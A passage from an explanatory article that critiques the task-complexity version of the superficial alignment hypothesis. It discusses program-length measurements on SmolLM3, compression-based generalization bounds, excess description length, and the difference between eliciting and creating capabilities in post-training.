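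The best score at that length, 58.4%, is also too low. A program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits can hold all the weights of the post-trained SmolLM3, which scores 82.8%. The true curve for the pretrained model must therefore reach 82.8% at about that length or sooner, instead of levelling off at 58.4%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't estimate how complex a task is without a model, although the hypothesis holds only if this complexity is high. The poor results with random weights suggest that it is, but they only show that a few training methods failed. The definition gives no threshold for a short program or a high score. The team sees no principled way to choose one, so they report the whole curve.

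The lengths of the shortest programs depend heavily on what is counted. Switching from Python to another general-purpose language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which doesn't matter for a program of a billion bits but could easily exceed 4,358 bits. The libraries that load and run the model aren't counted, though they are much longer than the programs themselves.

More importantly, this measure ignores the computation needed to find a program and to run it. The 13 numbers trained by Morris and colleagues take up only 208 bits, but finding them took about 90,000 attempts at mathematics problems. A short program could contain one mathematics problem and a reinforcement learning script that makes 1.6 million attempts at it, as in the earlier one-problem experiment, but most people wouldn't call that much training superficial. Even perfect chess is simple by this measure, because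 a short program could search every possible game to the end, though no computer could ever finish running it.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately use the gap between the search and its result. They train a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then train a tiny one to imitate it and round off the tiny adapter's weights. The tiny adapter keeps 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy and is on average 14,796 times more compressible.

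Its small size makes it possible to prove that the model hasn't just memorised its training problems. With high probability, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least the accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty of roughly

√( C · ln 2 / 2m ),

where C is the length of the compressed update in bits and m is the number of training problems. For an update of 4,000 bits and the 456,285 mathematics problems in the study, the penalty is about 5.5 percentage points. The full formula adds some smaller terms.

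Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model "new capabilities that generalize beyond the training data". Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat short programs as evidence that adaptation is superficial. The length of an update evidently doesn't show whether the ability it produces is new.

Another problem with the comparison before and after post-training is that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included material from GSM8K's training set and instructions like those in IFEval. The models had therefore been trained on the kinds of tasks being tested, which the team acknowledges could partly explain why the programs became so short. To separate out this effect, the team also tested translation and a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but it plots the results without discussing them.

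The comparison also includes midtraining, since the earlier checkpoint comes from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in midtraining and 37.5 billion different tokens in post-training. None of this data counts toward the 10⁴ bits, because its effects are already in the model's weights. A short program for a post-trained model therefore doesn't show that post-training added little.

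### Other ways to draw the line

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a related measure, which counts only the information that helps a model with new examples. For n training examples,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L,

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number of bits the final model needs for an answer it hasn't seen.

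Suppose that, in a set of 100 examples, the first ten answers take 8 bits each to encode, the other 90 take 2 bits each, and the final model needs 2 bits for each new answer. The answers take 260 bits in total, so the excess description length is 260 − (100 × 2) = 60 bits. The other 200 bits are details that the model can't predict even after training, such as arbitrary choices of wording. A task-complexity program built from the same examples would have to include all 260 bits. If the answers were random, the excess would be close to zero, because the model would have learned nothing that helps with new examples.

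*Bits That Count*, presented at the same 2026 conference as the task-complexity paper, applies this measure to several families of models. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had already learned about the task. The measure addresses the original question more directly than program length does, because it is meant to distinguish the two kinds of learning. However, it is defined for supervised training on given answers, so it doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning. Donoway and colleagues also warn that learning the answer format can produce an early drop in the number of bits needed to encode the answers, unrelated to gaining an ability.

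Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, account for computation by asking what a base model can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. In their terms, post-training elicits a capability when it makes such behaviour more reliable, and creates one when it makes new behaviour achievable in practice.

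They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀ is the base model's probability for a response y and R is its reward, the best possible trained model gives it a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer is 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The right answer becomes the more likely of the two once e^(1/β) exceeds 1,000, which happens when β falls below about 0.145. A small change in the penalty can then produce what looks like a sudden new skill, although the base model could already give the right answer about once in a thousand attempts.

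Li and Liu present their distinction as a diagnostic idea rather than a quantity with one correct estimate. Like task complexity, it has no natural threshold. A laboratory with an automatic checker may be able to find an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, while an ordinary user may not.

### A rescue or a weaker claim?

The original hypothesis makes claims about where knowledge comes from and what tuning teaches, but the task-complexity version makes neither claim. A 4,000-bit program might teach a format, correct a bad habit or supply a missing fact, and its length doesn't show which. Other recent work still separates form from reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that minimal supervised training was enough to teach a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved its reasoning.

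The new version is also harder to refute. It is only the claim that many complex tasks become simple with a pretrained model, so a task that still needs a long program doesn't refute it. Few critics would deny that pretraining makes mathematics or translation far easier to learn.

It therefore replaces the original hypothesis with a weaker one that measurements can support, but keeps LIMA's idea that a small amount of well-chosen information can make a pretrained model useful. The 4,358-bit program is better evidence for this idea than a preference test, because GSM8K questions have fixed answers.

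The measurements don't support the broader conclusion in the paper's lay summary, that "post-training does not add much new information". They show how little information can be enough for a good score, but they don't measure how much a developer's post-training adds. No program the team found raised the pretrained SmolLM3's GSM8K score above 58.4%, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%.
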